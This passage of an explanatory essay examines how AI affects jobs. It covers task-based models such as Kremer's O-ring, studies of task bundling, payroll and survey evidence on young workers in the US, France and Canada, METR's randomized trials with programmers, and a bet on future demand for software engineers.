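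The gap also appears inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with agents' horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

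These ratios exaggerate the conflict with METR because the horizons are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and many are far longer than METR's older tasks could measure. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a 100-hour horizon as 100 hours of an employee's work.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had given six models tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it applies to employees. None of the models met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

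A model well below that standard can still be useful if someone briefs it and checks the result. Brand and Burnham expect that models with high scores on tests like GDPval will first change professions the way coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

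## What labour studies and firms show

A profession whose members mostly plan, delegate and check could end up employing as many people as before or very few, depending partly on whether one badly done task spoils the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, neither of whom would earn most of a normal wage.

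The economist Michael Kremer modelled such work in 1993. His model takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the quality of every task:

*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Each quality lies between 0 and 1. A person who scores 0.95 on each of ten tasks produces 0.95^10, or about 0.60. An AI that is perfect on nine tasks but scores 0.5 on the tenth produces 0.50, so an employer who could have only one would keep the person. If the AI does the nine and the person does the tenth, they produce 0.95. The AI alone would produce more than the person alone once it scored above about 0.60 on the tenth task, but the firm would still gain from having a person do that task until the AI reached 0.95.

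People can still lose their jobs. If the ten tasks take equally long, someone who does only the tenth can support ten times as much output. The firm then needs one person where it used to need ten, unless it sells more.

The person could instead spend the extra time doing the remaining task better. Gans and Goldfarb build their model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) around this possibility. If spending ten times as long on the tenth task cut her error rate from 5% to 0.5%, output would rise from 0.95 to 0.995. They conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also argue that the usual exposure scores, which add up the tasks AI could do in each occupation, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

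The score of 0.95 assumes that the firm knows which tasks to give to the person, and firms often don't. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, apparently because people overruled the AI at the wrong times. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. These AIs were much weaker than today's, but people may find it even harder to know when to overrule a better one.

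### Weak links across an economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to economic growth. They combine the output of different tasks as

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below 1, so every task is essential. With *σ* = 1/2, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*ₙ)

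Ten tasks with an output of 10 each give a total of 1. If machines raise the output of nine tasks to infinity, the total rises only to 10, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. Moving people from the nine automated tasks to the last one would raise the total further. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

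American history fits the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been about 87% lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines and people improving at their actual rates. So most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did.

In their simulations of the future, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone.

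These dates are speculative. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks firms automated in which year, and they call this measurement "heroic". Also, past machines each automated a few tasks. The third answer expects an AI that learns new jobs as easily as people do. Such an AI might remove many weak links at about the same time, which has no precedent in the historical data.

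### Redesigning work around the weak task

Firms can reorganise the ten tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a series of steps and let the firm choose whether a person or AI does each one. In the model, a person has to check any AI step whose output goes to another person, but when several AI steps come in a row, only the last has to be checked.

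Having the AI do a whole job and checking only the final result can save time even when the AI is unreliable at one step. In an invented example, a data scientist fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at fetching and drafting but only 60% of the time at the analysis. Checking any result takes her 20 minutes, and she can do the analysis herself in 30. If the analysis were the only step, she should do it herself, because getting one good analysis from the AI takes an average of 20/0.6, or 33, minutes of checking. But if she does the analysis within the larger job, she also has to check the fetched data and the draft separately, and the whole job takes her about 72 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and she checks only the report, it succeeds 54% of the time, and she spends an average of 37 minutes checking to get a good report.

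So a firm may give the AI a step that a person does better. The example assumes that the person catches every error and that each of the AI's attempts has an independent chance of success. If the AI always fails on the same datasets, as agents often do, she will have to analyze those herself.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on descriptions of business processes and on the task lists of US occupations, which they put in order with a language model. Their data on which tasks people give to AI came from Anthropic's records of Claude use. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance, and people were more likely to give the AI a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. People gave AI fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps were scattered. These findings are evidence about how people already use AI, but they don't measure how much labour the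 new arrangements save.

Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives the example of radiologists, whom the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to displace. Radiology is still among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and what they learn from one of these tasks helps with the others.

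*Workflows and Automation* treats learning as the main reason for bundling tasks. People may keep doing a task that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. For example, an accountant who books payments herself is more likely to notice that a client is in trouble. Automating the first few tasks in such a bundle may therefore add almost nothing to output, while automating the rest adds a lot.

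*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) assumes that people will always do some of the evaluation, however capable AI becomes. In its example, a 10% fall in the human labour needed to carry out tasks reduces total labour by 7.5% in one occupation and by 5.7% in another that involves more evaluation. The assumption is reasonable where a client wants a person to take responsibility, but it takes for granted the point on which the three answers disagree.

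*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while the firm eliminates the junior job that used to include the automated task. The employment studies may show whether this is happening.

### What each answer predicts

If breadth and parallel copies are enough to automate only common tasks, job losses should be concentrated in occupations made up of those tasks. People whose value comes from years of experience should do better, even in those occupations. If they are enough to automate nearly all work, the losses should spread to experienced people as models improve.

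Critics who think most work requires learning on the job expect AI to take over tasks but few whole jobs. They would also expect newcomers to suffer first, because newcomers haven't yet learned what a fixed model can't learn. A fall in junior hiring therefore doesn't tell us whether these critics are right. A better test is what happens to workers with ten years' experience.

If the third answer is right, little will change outside AI companies until automated research has produced a better learner, so employment figures from 2026 can hardly count against that answer.

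### American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, as rated by GPT-4.

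There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

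The change came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. This is consistent with firms giving AI the work they would have given to new graduates, but also with a general hiring freeze, which hurts people who don't have a job yet.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter more for employment than how much they use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating, where the user hands over a whole task, or assisting, where the user and Claude work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by both kinds of use and by total use. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use had about 10% lower employment growth among people aged 22 to 25. The effect shrank steadily with age and was under 1% for people over 40. Assisting use had no clear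 effect for young people, but was associated with about 2.4% higher employment growth among people aged 41 to 49.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks the same payrolls, shows the same contrast. The number of young software developers and customer-service workers has fallen a lot, while the number of young home health aides has grown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and complements what they learn from practice. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practical knowledge, even when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. But in that comparison, the slower growth for young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge was no longer significant.

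This age pattern is roughly what critics of fixed models would expect. It also fits the narrower version of the first answer, but not the claim that breadth is already enough for nearly all work. The pattern could change if models improve, and firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced people.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the case for an AI effect is flawed. Firms may have cut hiring because borrowing became expensive after American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations, each time comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how much further young people's employment fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, using firms present since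 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices.

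Education is the bigger problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or AI may have its effect through education, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom and were over by late 2022. The remaining 17 came after ChatGPT's release, so a simple return to normal is unlikely to explain them.

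The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 in a large government survey, and the survey's range included zero. The ADP customers in the payroll sample tend to be large firms, so the government survey deserves more weight as a measure of how American graduates in general are doing.

### France and Canada

The French results look similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks than in others (*Generative AI*, Banque de France, October 2026). Fewer contracts ended too. Total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

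Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports a fall in permanent hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, citing a study that covers more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and says that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. The effects of remote work and AI are therefore hard to separate, because a job that consists of sending and receiving files suits both a remote worker and an AI.

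The Canadian evidence differs. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The agency sorted jobs by whether AI was more likely to help workers or replace them, then compared hiring rates in the six months before November 2022 with those in the six months before August 2026.

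| Jobs | Hiring rate, 2022 | Hiring rate, 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI, ages 15–29 | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| More open to replacement by AI, ages 15–29 | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

Young Canadians lost more ground in the jobs that AI affects least. If AI were the main cause, we would expect the opposite. The two six-month periods cover different seasons, which could distort the comparison if the agency didn't adjust for summer jobs. Coding is the exception, but its hiring rate was above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people then. Mehdi also points to American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration.

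The American study counts people in jobs at a fixed set of mostly large firms, while the Canadian study measures the rate at which a cross-section of the country finds work. Large firms may have changed their graduate recruitment before other employers did. But an AI effect shared by both countries, of the size seen in the ADP data, would still be hard to reconcile with the Canadian figures.

Researchers who study individual firms also disagree. A study of American résumés and job advertisements, summarized by the Stanford lab, found that firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, by contrast, young workers in jobs exposed to AI were falling behind whether or not their employers encouraged its use. Danish employees may be using AI without encouragement, or something other than AI may be holding young people back.

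### Can't, or haven't yet?

The absence of widespread job losses could mean that AI can't do most jobs, or that firms haven't yet adopted it. According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms' adoption is still modest.

Véronique Genre and Léo Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. Thirty-eight percent of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. Some of these firms probably haven't looked hard enough, but others may have work that doesn't suit a model with no experience of the firm. Over the next three years,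 firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

Two kinds of evidence are mostly unaffected by slow adoption. In tests on freelance projects, no cautious manager limits the use of AI, yet the best agent satisfied evaluators on only about 16% of projects. AI companies are as eager to use their own models as any firm could be, but the median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. Slow adoption can't explain either result, so limited ability must account for a good part of the work AI hasn't taken over.

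The effect of regulation is harder to isolate, and none of these employment studies does so. A law that requires a licensed auditor to sign a company's accounts keeps a person in the job even if an AI could do all the work. In the O-ring model, that signature looks just like a task on which the AI scores zero. Comparing the same task in licensed and unlicensed occupations could help distinguish legal requirements from limits on what the AI can do. If AI took over bookkeeping for small shops but not the same bookkeeping in an audit, the law would be the more likely reason.

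#### Trials with programmers

Controlled trials avoid most of these problems because they assign AI use at random. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Reports from inside firms about how much time AI saves should therefore be treated with some suspicion.

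METR's follow-up, which began later that year, suggested that AI sped programmers up instead. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These results predate the much stronger agents of 2026.

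The first trial tested AI where it should be weakest, against people who had years of experience with one program. Critics of fixed models can cite the slowdown as a sign of how much such experience matters. But the estimates improved within about a year, even though the models still weren't learning from one task to the next.

### Patel's bet on software engineers

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel bets that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The bet is useful because AI companies have worked harder to automate programming than any other job, and two years is soon enough to check the result.

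Whether he wins depends on customers as well as on AI. Say AI makes each engineer *s* times as productive, and the price of software falls in proportion. If a 1% lower price leads customers to buy *ε*% more, the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of

*s*^(*ε* − 1)

If engineers become twice as productive, firms need 41% more of them when *ε* is 1.5 and 29% fewer when it is 0.5. Better AI makes either effect larger, as long as every project still needs an engineer. Once AIs can finish projects without one, the formula no longer applies, and cheap software doesn't raise demand for engineers.

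The early evidence for Patel's bet is mixed at best. Young American developers are faring worse in the job market, and Canadian firms hire for coding jobs at a lower rate than in 2022. But his bet is about all engineers, and firms could want more engineers with experience while hiring fewer graduates.

Employment figures alone won't settle the bet, since firms might employ more engineers only because pay has dropped. If employment and real pay have both risen or both fallen by 2028, demand for engineers has almost certainly moved the same way. Patel could win because lower prices bring in many more software buyers, even if AI does most of the work on each project. If he loses because firms finish whole projects without engineers, it will be much harder to argue that AIs must learn as people do before they can automate jobs full of unfamiliar problems.
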